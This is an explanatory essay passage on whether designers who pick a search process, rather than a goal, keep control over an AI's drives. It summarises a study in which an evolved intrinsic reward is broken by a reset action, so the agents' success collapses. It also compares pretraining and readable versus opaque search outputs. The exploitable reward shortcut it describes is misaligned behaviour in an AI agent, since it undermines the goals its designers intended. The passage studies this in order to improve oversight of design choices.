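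With a process, the company chooses only a score and some environments, and a program finds the drive. The company then knows that the drive worked in those environments, but not that it will work elsewhere. Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, tested how much protection such a search gives. His agents solved puzzles in small simulated rooms and had four needs, which they could relieve by seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping it, or operating a door or box. Each need h ran from 0 to 1 and started at 0.5. The drive was

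V = sum of (weight × h²) over the four needs

and the agent's reward at each step, besides the reward for solving the puzzle, was the fall in V. An evolutionary search tried 120 settings of the weights and of how fast each need fell and refilled.

The selected drives helped agents on a puzzle that the search had not used. Agents with these drives succeeded 45.7% of the time, averaged over training, compared with 0.4% for agents with no drives. Agents with an earlier hand-designed reward, whose events Metoyer had matched to that puzzle, did better, succeeding 76.8% of the time.

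Metoyer then retrained agents with the selected drives on one of the original puzzles, and let a previously useless action set all four needs to zero. The selected weights were 0.554, 0.632, 0.966 and 0.406, so using this reset at the start earned

0.5² × (0.554 + 0.632 + 0.966 + 0.406) ≈ 0.64

This is also the most an agent could earn from its needs in a whole attempt. Average success fell from 82.9% to 13.6%, below the 28.6% for agents with no drives in a separate set of runs.

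Late in training, the agents used the reset on 7.9% of steps, less than the 14.3% expected from choosing at random among the seven actions, so they hadn't simply learned to overuse it. A likelier explanation is that the reset removed their guidance. Three of the needs never refilled, so picking up a key after a reset didn't relieve any need. An agent acting at random has a 95% chance of using the reset within 20 steps, usually before it can learn much from its needs.

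Metoyer concludes that a search can select only against failures that occur during it, and recommends including in the search any exploits people can anticipate. People who choose a process therefore still have to imagine what could go wrong. His test covered only one exploit in one simple puzzle, but a larger search couldn't select against a failure that never occurred in it either.

People could give up still more control by choosing no score and letting programs copy themselves, so that whichever copied best became common. Rewards in natural evolution keep evolving and have no clear fixed point, according to *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020). The people who started such a process would have designed its rules but could say very little about the drives it would produce.

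Developers who pretrain a model to predict the next token are choosing a process more than a goal. They choose the loss and the text, but any goals the model's characters have come mostly from the people who wrote that text for their own reasons. In this respect, a base model's goals may be less designed than those of a curious robot, whose drive is a formula that somebody picked. Rewarding the model for correct bills then moves it back towards a goal that people chose.

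How much control people keep also depends on whether they can read what the process produced. Metoyer's search produced twelve numbers, and anyone who reads them can see that the agent gets its largest reward for dropping something. DeepMind's search produced a neural network, which is much harder to read. A company that inspected the twelve numbers, changed one and then used the result would have chosen the drive as well as the process.
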